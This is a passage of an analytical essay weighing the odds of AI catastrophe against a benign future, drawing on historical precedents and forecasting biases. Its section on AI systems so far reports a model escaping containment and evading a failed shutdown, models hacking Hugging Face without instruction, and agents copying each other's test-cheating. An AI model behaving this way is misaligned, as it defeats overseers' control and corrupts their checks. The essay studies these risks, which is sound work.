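A defender of Cowen could use these difficulties to argue that no number is justified. The result of counting scenarios depends on how someone splits them up, the result of a 50% rule depends on which questions someone asks, and an average depends on weights that nobody knows how to set. If no way of dividing the futures is better than the others, a person might reasonably say that the risk is between 1% and 90% and refuse to be more precise. The odds of a benign future would then range from 99 to 1 in favour to 9 to 1 against.

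People still have to decide what to do. A column carried by Advisor Perspectives (2023) argued that existential risks are very hard to estimate in the abstract and that asking for someone's probability of doom is the wrong approach. It recommended accepting that AI won't stop and asking how to make it safer, which is a question about particular systems and circumstances. Someone defending the larger decision to go ahead could appeal to experience. The people who adopted fire, printing and electricity couldn't foresee the consequences either, and they did well to proceed and deal with problems as they appeared. If they had waited for a reliable long-term forecast, they would never have started. That this approach has worked many times under similar ignorance is some reason to use it again, even if nobody can turn that record into a probability.

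This position seems more defensible than the claim that catastrophe is unlikely because every scenario is. But someone who holds it can't also call catastrophe a distant possibility, if that means an improbable one, or share Cowen's expectation that AI won't be that bad, because both are judgements about where in the range the truth lies.

The habit of going ahead also worked when people survived their mistakes and could learn from them. Fires destroyed whole cities, and the survivors rebuilt in brick. The two sides disagree largely about whether people could recover from a serious mistake with transformative AI, and the habit's past success can't settle that. Alexander pointed out that, instead of the history of technology, one could look at what happened to earlier human species when a more intelligent one appeared.

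## Which outcome has closer precedents

If a forecaster discounts benign and catastrophic futures equally for being strange, their relative odds stay the same. Discounting one more heavily requires a reason, which is usually precedent. Skeptics of catastrophe point to humanity's survival so far and to technologies that people feared and then got used to. People who expect catastrophe point to the mammoths, which humans may have helped drive to extinction. Other precedents include the many cases in which less capable people direct more capable ones, and some experience with AI itself.

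### Two hundred thousand years of survival

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used humanity's age to work out how high the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes could be. They assumed that this risk, μ, has stayed constant, which gives:

P(surviving t years) = e^(−μt)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. Our species would have had only a 10% chance of lasting that long if the yearly risk of extinction were 1 in 87,000, and about a one in a million chance if it were 1 in 14,000. So the true risk is probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. Using the whole genus *Homo*, which is about 2 million years old, the same 10% threshold gives a yearly risk of 1 in 870,000. The extinction rates of other mammals and the frequency of large asteroid impacts are consistent with these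 limits.

A limit of 1 in 87,000 a year works out to about 0.11% over a century. The median skeptic's estimate of the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 is almost the same, at 0.12%. This is presumably a coincidence, because the limit covers only dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk over human history, such as asteroids, and not new machines.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues stress this themselves, and use nuclear weapons to show how far a new danger could exceed the limit. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit. Someone who looked only at the previous 200,000 years would have seen no sign of this risk. The record may also slightly understate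 natural dangers. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, cite the risk researcher Seth Baum's warning that modern civilisation is fragile in ways that could make an old threat worse.

Another worry is survivorship bias, since nobody would be doing the calculation if humanity had died out early. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with models in which people must reach some stage, such as writing or science, before they can study their own past. If that stage arrives by chance in a single step, the limits change by less than a factor of two, because in a very dangerous world the few who reached science would have had to reach it quickly. For example, if extinction typically came within 1,000 years and science typically took a million, those few would reach science after about 1,000 years on average. People who look back on 200,000 years of history are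 therefore unlikely to live in such a world.

This defence fails if science needs a long and nearly fixed amount of time, which seems implausible. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe.

The defence is also much weaker for modern technology, where the record covers only decades. If a nuclear war had killed everyone in 1962, nobody could now cite the years since 1945 as evidence that people handle dangerous inventions well. Near misses and smaller disasters are better evidence because people survive to count them.

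### Technologies that people feared

Past technologies resemble AI more than asteroids do, since people made them and could change them. Several famous predictions of disaster have also failed. For half a century, some writers warned that population growth might cause civilisation to collapse, but, as ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note, researchers increasingly expect the population to peak and start falling this century. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2022) uses the "population bomb" as an example of a compelling abstract argument that led to a false prediction because it didn't fit reality well enough. She thinks fears about AI could turn out the same way.

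Fears about particle colliders are an even better example for the skeptics. Some people worried that a collider might create a black hole or another object that would destroy the Earth, and published estimates of the risk from one machine ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 million. Physicists replied that cosmic rays constantly collide at much higher energies without doing any harm. This was a good reply because it drew on a huge set of past cases that share almost everything relevant with collider experiments, whereas no such set exists for machines that outthink people.

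A list of false alarms would give much weaker evidence. Suppose that 20 technologies had each provoked a serious warning of human extinction, and that none had caused it. By the 10% standard that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used, we could rule out only extinction rates above about 11% per technology. Ruling out rates above 0.12% would take about 1,900 false alarms. Someone who thinks the risk from AI is that low has to rely mostly on other reasons, such as the skeptics' belief that the world changes slowly.

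It would also be hard to compile the list fairly, because heeding a warning can prevent the disaster it predicts. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research on "mirror bacteria". These synthetic organisms would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, and they might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. If everyone stops the research, no disaster will follow, and someone may later count the warning as a false alarm.

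Nuclear weapons are hard to classify for a similar reason. The nuclear powers have cut their arsenals from a peak of more than 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,500, which is decent evidence for the skeptics' claim that people respond to danger. But one team of scientists estimates that a war between Russia and the United States could still kill more than 5 billion people. If Kennedy's odds were anywhere near right, the world has avoided nuclear war so far in large part through luck.

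AI differs most clearly from other dangerous machines in how engineers can make it safe. A reactor doesn't look for gaps in its own safeguards, and a new airliner behaves much like the last one. Engineers in such industries can therefore write "safety cases", structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough to run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes the company's aspiration to do the same for the training of its most advanced models. It acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because AI becomes more complex in unforeseen ways at each new level of ability.

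### When humans arrived

According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the concerned participants in the 2023 study started from a different historical record, in which the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, such as large mammals on most continents.

Over roughly the last 50,000 years, Australia lost almost 90% of its genera (groups of closely related species) of mammals heavier than about 44 kilograms. South America lost a little over 80% and North America a little over 70%. Eurasia lost about a third and Africa about a fifth.

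Researchers still argue about the causes. Those who blame humans point out that the Australian losses came tens of thousands of years before the American ones, as human settlement did. Large animals that breed slowly suffered most, as one would expect from hunting, and many of the lineages had survived earlier swings between warm and cold. Africa may have lost fewer large species because its animals evolved alongside humans and learned to avoid them. Those who blame the climate reply that the American extinctions happened around the time of abrupt climate changes at the end of the last ice age, and that archaeologists have found few kill sites for most of the vanished species. Many researchers think both causes mattered. The human role is easier to isolate on islands. In New Zealand the moa, a group of giant flightless birds, died out within a couple of centuries of people's arrival, with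 no comparable change in the climate.

Even if humans caused most of these extinctions, the base rate depends heavily on which animals we count. According to *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* (2020), about 543 species of vertebrates are known to have disappeared since 1900. At the natural rate, only about nine of the 29,400 species in that study would die out in the 150 years to 2050. People have clearly made extinction far more common, but 543 is still less than 2% of 29,400, while the rate for the large mammals of North America is above 70%. Humans are large and slow to breed, like mammoths, but also numerous, adaptable and found almost everywhere, like rats.

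These figures cover only extinction, but a catastrophic future also includes permanent loss of control. The animals did much worse on that measure. Hardly any species that people took a serious interest in has kept control of its own fate. There are more than a billion cattle, for example, but they have no say in what happens to them.

We have good reason to be careful with this record, though. The continents aren't independent trials, because the same species arrived on all of them. The best additional cases are our closest relatives, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that our lineage probably drove some of them to extinction. Even with those cases, the record covers only one highly intelligent lineage and its effects on others.

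Grace also doubts that intelligence generally leads to control. Elephants, for example, are much cleverer than gnats but don't rule them. She thinks humans became powerful mainly by sharing discoveries and accumulating them over generations. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. This is a fair objection to treating intelligence as a single quantity that decides who wins, but it isn't very reassuring, because Grace's own best guess is that AI would be better than people at absorbing stored knowledge and at coordinating.

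The most important difference is that mammoths didn't make humans. They couldn't choose what humans would want, test humans in small numbers or shut them down. People can at least try to do all of this with AI. How much that helps depends on whether developers can give an AI the goals they intend, so neither side can settle the matter with the animal record.

### Directing someone more capable

In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, said at a conference in Las Vegas that a mother and her baby were the only model he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He suggested that developers should build something like maternal instincts into AI, but admitted that he didn't know how they could do it.

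A baby can't force its mother to care for it. Its crying works because evolution has given her a strong desire to look after it. The comparison therefore gives some hope that a more capable being could treat people well, but it is a poor example of the less capable side having control. Parents decide where a baby lives, what it eats and who may pick it up. If humanity were permanently in that position, it would have lost control of its fate, however kindly the machines behaved. Babies also grow up, which is part of what their parents want. AI would treat people as parents treat a baby only if developers could instil the right kind of care in it, which Yudkowsky and Soares think they can't yet do.

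Other relationships involve more control than Hinton's example. Most of an airline's shareholders couldn't run it or understand its engineering reports, but together they can replace the people who do. Managers sometimes use their better knowledge to enrich themselves, so owners rely on auditors, courts, pay that depends on results, and rivals who would like the manager's job. This works tolerably well, partly because managers need a salary and fear prison, and auditors are about as clever as they are. If the manager were an AI that outperformed people at nearly all cognitive work, the owners would probably need another AI to audit it, and they would have to trust that one too.

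Some of these restraints might still work on AI, at least for a while. Grace points out that a person's power depends heavily on what society lets them do, such as own property, vote, hold office and be believed. AI systems don't have these advantages by default, and the money they earn goes to their owners. Employers may also prefer a slightly worse worker they can trust. Grace thinks such disadvantages could stop somewhat superhuman machines from gaining much power, though she sees a constant risk that persuasive ones would talk people into handing it over.

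People might hand over control to AI without being persuaded to. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, argue that a firm whose staff check every decision an AI makes will be slower than a rival that lets the AI decide. Each firm might prefer to keep some discretion, but competition would push all of them to give it up. Growiec and Prettner expect such a handover to be irreversible, because the machines would keep improving much faster than people. Rules that bound every competitor would relieve the pressure. Governments have often imposed such rules on dangerous products at home, but this is harder when the competitors are in different countries.

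Armies are a harder test, since soldiers could overpower the civilians who command them. In many countries soldiers have obeyed for generations, partly because of habit, law, divided commands and the need for pay. But civilian control also fails fairly often. Between 1950 and 2010 there were more than 450 attempted coups worldwide, and about half succeeded, though hardly any happened in rich, long-established democracies. Good institutions can evidently keep a stronger party obedient for a very long time.

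But a coup leader needs thousands of people to cooperate and can't be sure they will. Many soldiers would refuse to fire on their neighbours, whereas an army of machines running the same software might all obey. Growiec and Prettner suggest that the pressure to let AI make decisions may be strongest in the military, where losing this restraint would matter most. The consequences might also be harder to undo. People have overthrown many military governments, but a catastrophic future is one in which they permanently lose the power to do so.

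### Corporations

Grace tests the standard argument for AI catastrophe by applying it to corporations. Corporations pursue goals because doing so pays. Nobody knows how to make those goals match the interests of humanity, and profit is only a rough substitute. Corporations already outperform individuals at many things and can do things no individual could, so they should be able to gain more and more power at our expense. By this reasoning, they should eventually take control of the future from humans. Corporations do cause serious problems, but few people expect them to end human control. So if the argument implies that they will, something must be missing from it.

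Grace anticipates the reply that corporations are different because they consist of people, or because they aren't clever or coherent enough. She answers that the argument about AI then has to mention the difference and show that it matters.

It probably matters that corporations consist of people. If a company's directors decided to poison a city, they would need employees to carry out the plan, and some of those employees would call the police. The directors also have families and breathe the same air as everyone else. A company in which AI did all the work and made all the decisions would lack these restraints. Growiec and Prettner mention other researchers' scenario in which such companies form a self-contained "production web", trading with one another and no longer serving human needs. Corporations are therefore a good precedent for control, but one that weakens once organisations no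 longer need people.

The difference in capability matters as well. A corporation can do more than any individual, but not more than everyone else combined. Grace makes a similar point about AI using the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It took about 100,000 people several years, even though John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists of the century, worked on it. A machine somewhat cleverer than him shouldn't be able to outdo a whole society. Grace accepts that the total amount of machine thinking could change this, and she thinks AI as capable as a million present-day civilisations probably could take over.

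She concluded in 2022 that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she couldn't see why anyone would think it overwhelmingly likely. The corporations argument supports about the same conclusion. It is a strong objection to MIRI's figure above 90%, which requires confidence that every restraint on corporations would fail for AI, but a much weaker one to an estimate of 10%.

The older precedents for each outcome differ from transformative AI in a different way. The more capable party was human or consisted of humans in the cases where the less capable party kept control, and the less capable party had played no part in creating it in the cases where control was lost. Transformative AI would be unlike people, as people were unlike mammoths, but people would have made it, as they make corporations. A forecaster could reasonably give more weight to either similarity and discount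 one outcome somewhat more than the other. But these cases don't seem to justify dividing the probability of catastrophe by a hundred while leaving the probability of a benign future unchanged, or the reverse.

### AI systems so far

The closest precedent is present AI. AI systems now outperform people at some very demanding work, including much of mathematics, and they still mostly work on the problems people give them. This is evidence that people can direct something more capable than themselves. But it covers only particular kinds of work, and proving theorems gives a system few opportunities to take control of anything. Cases in which AI systems did something their developers had tried to prevent are more revealing.

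On September 20, 2026, a research model at OpenAI gained limited internet access. In response, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the model, which was supposed to be offline, contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. A monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model kept running for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

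OpenAI has since changed its procedures. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

A skeptic would see this as an example of how people keep control of a dangerous technology. The monitoring worked, a person stepped in when the automatic system failed, and the company accepted an expensive delay to fix the problem. The model's actions seem to have been aimed only at getting help with its question. Developers learn from each failure of this kind while the stakes are still fairly low.

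A pessimist would point out that OpenAI had already had a similar incident. That summer, during a test of their hacking abilities, its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target it, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI tightened its security, but *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the upgrades had proved insufficient. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the company expected to have to pause again. A model trying to hide could also have done a great deal in two and a half hours.

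Both readings fit the facts, because people on both sides expected incidents like this. What matters for the odds is how strongly each side expected them:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the incident if the future is benign ÷ chance of the incident if it is catastrophic)

Suppose an incident of this kind was 80% likely by now in worlds heading for a benign future, and 90% likely in worlds heading for catastrophe. Seeing one would then lower odds of 4 to 1 in favour of a benign future only to about 3.6 to 1. The trend should be more informative than any single case. A decline in the number and seriousness of escapes as models become more capable would be much more likely in a world where people will keep control than in one where they will lose it. OpenAI's two incidents within a few months are discouraging, but too few to establish a trend.

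The skeptics also hope that AI systems will keep each other in check. Vaid's (2026) experiments on groups of AI agents, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, are relevant to this hope. Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code would always fail it, and told them not to cheat and to report a task they couldn't complete as specified. There were 17 experiments with 20,111 agents in total, mostly using a single OpenAI model.

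Agents that worked alone cheated 7% of the time. When they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, 94% cheated. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw those submissions still cheated. Cheating also spread from a single planted cheater through networks of 256 agents. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

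This seems to weaken the hope that many AI systems would restrain a few dangerous ones. Although the reviewer did its job almost perfectly, about a third of the other agents still adopted the forbidden method. Developers who test models one at a time would miss the problem, because the same model behaved quite well alone.

The hopeful reading is that fairly simple measures greatly reduced cheating. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, but only 12 did after one honest agent posted a warning, and only 2 did after two warnings. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted a cheat, when 82% still cheated. The cheating also didn't always last. All 3,055 agents in the large networks followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem. One model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it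 could see an accepted cheat.

That last result suggests that training can produce an AI that resists bad examples, although the advantage may depend on the task. Hu and colleagues (2026), whom Vaid cites, found that an earlier Claude model copied its teammates' cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's models did. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and passing a faulty programming test is very different from seizing power.

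The experiment is most useful as evidence about whether AI systems fail independently. Suppose three AI supervisors each miss one dangerous action in ten. If their mistakes are independent, only one dangerous action in 1,000 will get past all three. If they always make the same mistakes, the second and third supervisors add nothing. Vaid's agents were far from independent, since one accepted cheat changed how most of them behaved. Supervisors from different developers might do better, particularly if they couldn't see each other's judgments before making their own.

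## How lists of steps and detailed stories change judged likelihood

The precedents allow very different estimates, so people who argue about AI usually go on to describe how events might unfold. Some break an outcome into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply the probabilities. Others tell a story and ask whether it sounds believable. Multiplying tends to make an outcome look unlikely, while telling a story tends to make it look likely. A forecaster who uses one method for catastrophe and the other for a benign future can therefore bias the comparison without noticing.

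### Two lists of five steps

Teshi, one of the concerned participants in the 2023 study, noticed that the two camps were doing the same calculation on opposite outcomes. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, a typical skeptic listed events that would all have to happen before humans went extinct, multiplied their probabilities and got a low number. Teshi called this "default-success" reasoning, because humanity survives if any event on the list fails to happen. The concerned group used default-failure reasoning, multiplying the probabilities of events needed for survival, and got a low number for survival.

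Suppose a skeptic assumes that transformative AI exists and lists five steps to catastrophe. An AI has to acquire a harmful goal, hide it from its developers, get hold of money and machines, outwit everyone who tries to stop it, and finish the job. The skeptic thinks each step is 80% likely if the earlier ones have happened:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 33%

The skeptic concludes that catastrophe has a 33% chance and a benign future 67%.

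A concerned forecaster lists five steps to safety. Researchers must find a way to give AI goals that people can live with, the method must work on machines smarter than its inventors, every leading developer must use it, governments must stop anyone who won't, and the arrangement must last. This forecaster also gives each step an 80% chance, and concludes that a benign future has a 33% chance and catastrophe 67%.

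Both forecasters could be right about the 33%, which would leave just over a third of the probability for futures in which neither list is completed. Humanity could be safe in some of these futures. Perhaps nobody works out how to give an AI the right goals, the first step on the safety list, but the AI's goals happen to require nothing that people need. Humanity could also lose control without the first step on the catastrophe list, if every AI does what its owner asks but people hand over one decision after another until they can't take any of them back. Each list omits some routes to its own outcome, and its forecaster counts all of those routes toward the opposite outcome.

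This missing third needs its own estimate. If it splits evenly, a benign future and catastrophe are equally likely, but if four fifths of it is safe, a benign future has a 60% chance. Longer lists leave a larger share to estimate. With ten steps at 80% each, each list gives only 11%, and nearly four fifths of the probability belongs to futures that neither forecaster described.

Wesley, another concerned participant, used a better method. Wesley traced 95% of their worry to two unsolved problems: how to supervise AI that is better at the work than its supervisors, and how to avoid AI that deceptively appears to share its developers' aims. If people solved both, Wesley expected things to be fine. If they didn't, Wesley still gave humanity about an even chance, because it might get lucky. Suppose there is a 60% chance that people solve both problems. The risk from failing to solve them is then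 40% × 50%, or 20%. A forecaster who treated the solutions as essential would have said 40%. Because Wesley's method states the 50% explicitly, other people can dispute it.

The skeptics' lists sometimes also included a step that belongs in an overall forecast of extinction but not in the conditional odds. When a participant called Hank summarised the skeptics' case, his first step was that somebody has to create a superintelligence.

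### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, worked through a list of this kind in much more detail. He considered AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. This AI also makes plans and understands how power over people would help those plans succeed. He gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

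| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build such AI at a feasible cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently powerless | 40% |
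| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%, so the chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe is about 95%. But about half of that 95% comes from worlds where such AI can't be built or people have little reason to build it. If it can be built and people have good reasons to build it, only the last four premises remain. Multiplying them gives 9.9%, or odds of about 9 to 1 in favour of avoiding the catastrophe.

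Carlsmith warned that such a calculation can mislead in several ways. For example, people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise tends to lower the result. Someone who never goes above 90% for a premise can't get above 73% with three premises, 53% with six or 35% with ten, however strong the evidence is.

People may also struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. Rosenberg and colleagues found signs of this when they asked participants to suppose that, by 2030, AIs had killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events. Such events looked like one of the strongest reasons for alarm when concerned participants spent about ten minutes on the question. But when they spent about an hour on it, the median participant said the events would lower their forecast of existential catastrophe from 28.4% to 17%, though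 one participant answered 90% and another 6%.

Forecasters who don't fully take in the earlier steps will treat the later ones as more independent than they are. Suppose that each of the five steps to catastrophe is 80% likely on average, but that all of them depend on how capable the AI turns out to be. Half the time it is so capable that every step is certain, and the rest of the time each step has a 60% chance. The probability of all five is then:

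0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6⁵ = 54%

A forecaster who multiplied five 80% probabilities would have said 33%. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps to safety could also give too low an estimate, since a world with competent governments and careful companies would probably manage most of those steps together.

Carlsmith also warned that the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. For instance, someone might build dangerous AI out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He thought he would add a percentage point or two for such cases. But he also pointed out that a short list can hide necessary steps, so cutting premises doesn't solve the problem.

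To check his answer, he restated the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and got about 5% again. He then turned it round to list the ways of avoiding catastrophe. There was a 35% chance that nobody could build the AI. If somebody could, there was a 65% chance that safe versions wouldn't be much harder to build. If they were much harder, there was still an 80% chance that the unsafe ones wouldn't disempower humanity:

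35% + (65% × 65%) + (65% × 35% × 80%) = 95%

This version adds the probabilities of the different ways to avoid catastrophe, whereas a list of steps to safety would have multiplied them as though humanity needed every one. The agreement between the versions doesn't show that the wording had no effect on him, because he deliberately kept his numbers consistent and was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

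Carlsmith called his estimate unstable. It ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he used his lowest and highest figures, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. He has since explained that his original numbers implied he would be about 92% confident of a good outcome even if such AI had already arrived. Multiplying the six steps together had hidden this conditional figure, and it changed his mind because, when he imagined actually facing machines that could outdo people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than it implied.

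### Ten steps to 0.4%

The same method can produce much lower numbers. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) applied it to the arrival of AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. The paper was an entry in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of such AI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%.

For five of their ten steps, people have to find the right algorithms (60%), make AI that learns faster than humans do (40%), get the cost of running it below $25 for an hour of human-level work (16%), build cheap and capable robots (60%), and produce enough chips and electricity (46%). Multiplied together, these probabilities come to 1.1%. The other five steps are dangers to avoid, and the chances of avoiding them are 70% for regulation, 90% for delay caused by AI itself, 70% for war, 90% for pandemics and 95% for a severe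 depression. The chance of avoiding all five is 38%, and the product of all ten steps is 0.4%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admitted that the low answer was partly "by construction", since almost any framework that multiplies ten probabilities will produce a small number. The ten steps would have to average about 79% to reach the judges' lowest figure of 10%, and 92% to reach 45%. So a forecaster who thinks 80% is already a confident estimate has more or less ruled out the judges' view before looking at any evidence about chips or robots.

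They asked themselves whether they had ignored parallel routes to the same result, or had failed to estimate each step as if the earlier ones had succeeded, and decided that they had done neither. They have a decent case on the second point, because they expected a world on its way to such AI to build chip factories and power stations much faster than today's world does, and to face a higher risk of war and regulation. On parallel routes, they argued that they had kept the steps generic and had not assumed a particular algorithm. That helps, but the robots are necessary only because the contest set such a high bar. Machines that did nearly all cognitive work could transform the world without them. Removing the robot step raises the overall probability only to 0.7%, though, so anyone who thinks the answer is far too low has to disagree with several estimates at once.

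Some well-informed people clearly do. Ege Erdil, the more cautious of the two researchers Patel interviewed in November 2026, gave 2040 as his median date for full automation, which means roughly a 50% chance by then. That is more than 100 times as high as 0.4%, for a date three years earlier. The definitions differ somewhat, and three years of rapid progress separate the two forecasts, but a gap this wide also gives reason to doubt the method. The ten steps also cover only whether the machines arrive, so even a correct 0.4% would leave open whether people could control them.

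### Why a story can seem likelier than its ending

Stories have the opposite effect. In July 1982, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the same suspension would occur. The second can't be more likely than the first, because it requires both the suspension and an invasion. But the average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with the invasion.

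Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern among 245 students in Canada. The students estimated a 2.2% chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, but a 3.1% chance of a California earthquake causing such a flood. Judging the more specific event to be more likely is called the conjunction fallacy. The researchers suggested that people naturally ask how likely an effect would be if its cause occurred, and that the answer, which is often fairly high, raises their estimate of the cause and effect together.

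Adding a motive, like adding a cause, can make an event seem more likely. In another of their experiments, students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked by likelihood what the police might conclude. They ranked "killed one of his employees" lower than "killed one of his employees to prevent him from talking to the police", although he might have had other reasons to kill. Similarly, "an AI kills everyone to stop people building a rival" may sound more plausible than "an AI kills everyone". A benign future, such as "people keep control of AI", may also sound more plausible once someone adds that a frightening accident leads to a treaty.

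In the forum essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky retells the experiment about Poland and asks readers how many details their favourite futurists add to their predictions. He has also warned against the opposite error, which he calls the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". Carlsmith cites it when discussing long lists of premises. The two warnings are compatible, because people can give the same chain of events too low a probability when they multiply its steps and too high a probability when they hear it as a story.

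Tversky and Kahneman also pointed out that scenarios make a plan that succeeds through a series of likely steps seem more probable than an equally likely failure that could happen in many unlikely ways. With AI, the outcome this bias favors depends on whose plan the story follows. A story about an AI that plots to take over makes takeover seem more likely, because humanity could survive through many small mishaps that no one would think to write down. A story about people who carefully build and supervise safe AI makes human control seem more likely, because such mishaps are how disaster would happen. A forecaster could correct for this by writing the story both ways and asking how many things could spoil each plan.

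### Naming the possibilities

Naming some of the ways an outcome could happen, which psychologists call unpacking, may be enough to raise the probability a forecaster gives it, even without a story. According to *Support Theory* (1994), by Tversky and Derek Koehler, people give an outcome a higher probability when someone unpacks it and a lower one when someone unpacks the alternative.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) tested this in *Probability Judgment in Medicine* by describing a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of the doctors divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and on average gave 50% to "none of the above". For the other half, the list also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. These doctors gave a total of 69% to the three extra diagnoses and "none of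 the above", which together cover the same cases as the first group's "none of the above". They gave gastroenteritis an average of 16%, compared with 31% in the first group, although both groups had the same information about the patient.

When each expert judges only one possible outcome, their probabilities can add up to more than 100%. Redelmeier and colleagues described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 doctors in Tel Aviv and asked each doctor how likely one of four outcomes was. The average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. Only one of these can happen, but the averages add up to 164%.

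This could affect AI forecasts in either direction. If a writer lists a cyberattack, an engineered virus, an army of robots and a slow economic takeover, with "things go well" as the only alternative, readers will probably overestimate the chance of catastrophe. They will probably underestimate it if the writer instead lists technical fixes, treaties, cautious companies and AIs that restrain each other, with "disaster" as the only alternative.

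The 2023 study may contain an example. The median skeptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause at least one of a set of very bad outcomes within a thousand years, but only a 0.12% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. Most of that difference must come from the longer period and the wider definition. But the researchers also listed the bad outcomes as separate possibilities. For example, they described extinction as something an AI might cause on purpose, by accident or through human misuse. Naming these possibilities may have raised the total, though we can't tell by how much from the published medians.

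Unpacking changes decisions as well as estimates. In another of the medical experiments, students considered a patient with a fever and a headache. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause, 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% when it also mentioned several more serious causes. People who hear a detailed list of possible AI disasters may likewise support stricter precautions than people who hear only that AI is risky. The stricter precautions may still be justified, since the less detailed description could make people too relaxed.

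A simple choice between two outcomes seems to cause less trouble. Redelmeier and colleagues asked one group of medical students how likely the heart patient was to survive his stay in hospital, and another group how likely he was to die. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to almost 100%. This is a reason to put the question about AI as a direct choice between a benign and a catastrophic future. But a total of 100% doesn't make either number correct, and judged probabilities don't always reach that total. *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports experiments in which some added up to more than 100% and others to less. The two lists of five steps add up to less, since they give each outcome 33% and so total only 66%.

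### What is easy to picture

Even imagining an event can make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) had 97 undergraduates picture the result of the 1976 American presidential election before it took place. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought a Carter victory was more likely than those who imagined Gerald Ford winning did. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) had already given a general explanation in *Availability*: people judge how common or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. This often works because common things are usually easier to recall, but vividness and recent experience also affect recall.

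People whose work is thinking about AI catastrophes, or about the diseases AI will cure, repeat Carroll's exercise every day. Each group's confidence probably comes partly from this repetition. Carlsmith acknowledged that he had a related problem because he mostly discussed these questions with his friends and colleagues, who were much more worried about AI than most people.

Cowen suspected that destruction is easier to describe than a coherent world. Blake made a similar complaint about the concerned participants, who had "a far easier time envisioning" catastrophes than benign futures. They are surely partly right. "Everyone dies" is a complete description of how things end, whereas anyone describing a good future has to explain who governs, how people live without jobs and why the machines keep obeying.

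But an ending can be easy to describe even when it is very hard to picture how it would come about. The skeptics doubted extinction partly because they couldn't see how an AI would reach everyone. Ume, on the concerned side, replied that a superintelligence might pursue a hundred strategies at once, and that a human couldn't be expected to think of many that would work. If Ume is right, Cowen's point applies best to readers who already accept that an AI could do it, while other readers may underestimate the risk because they can't picture the method.

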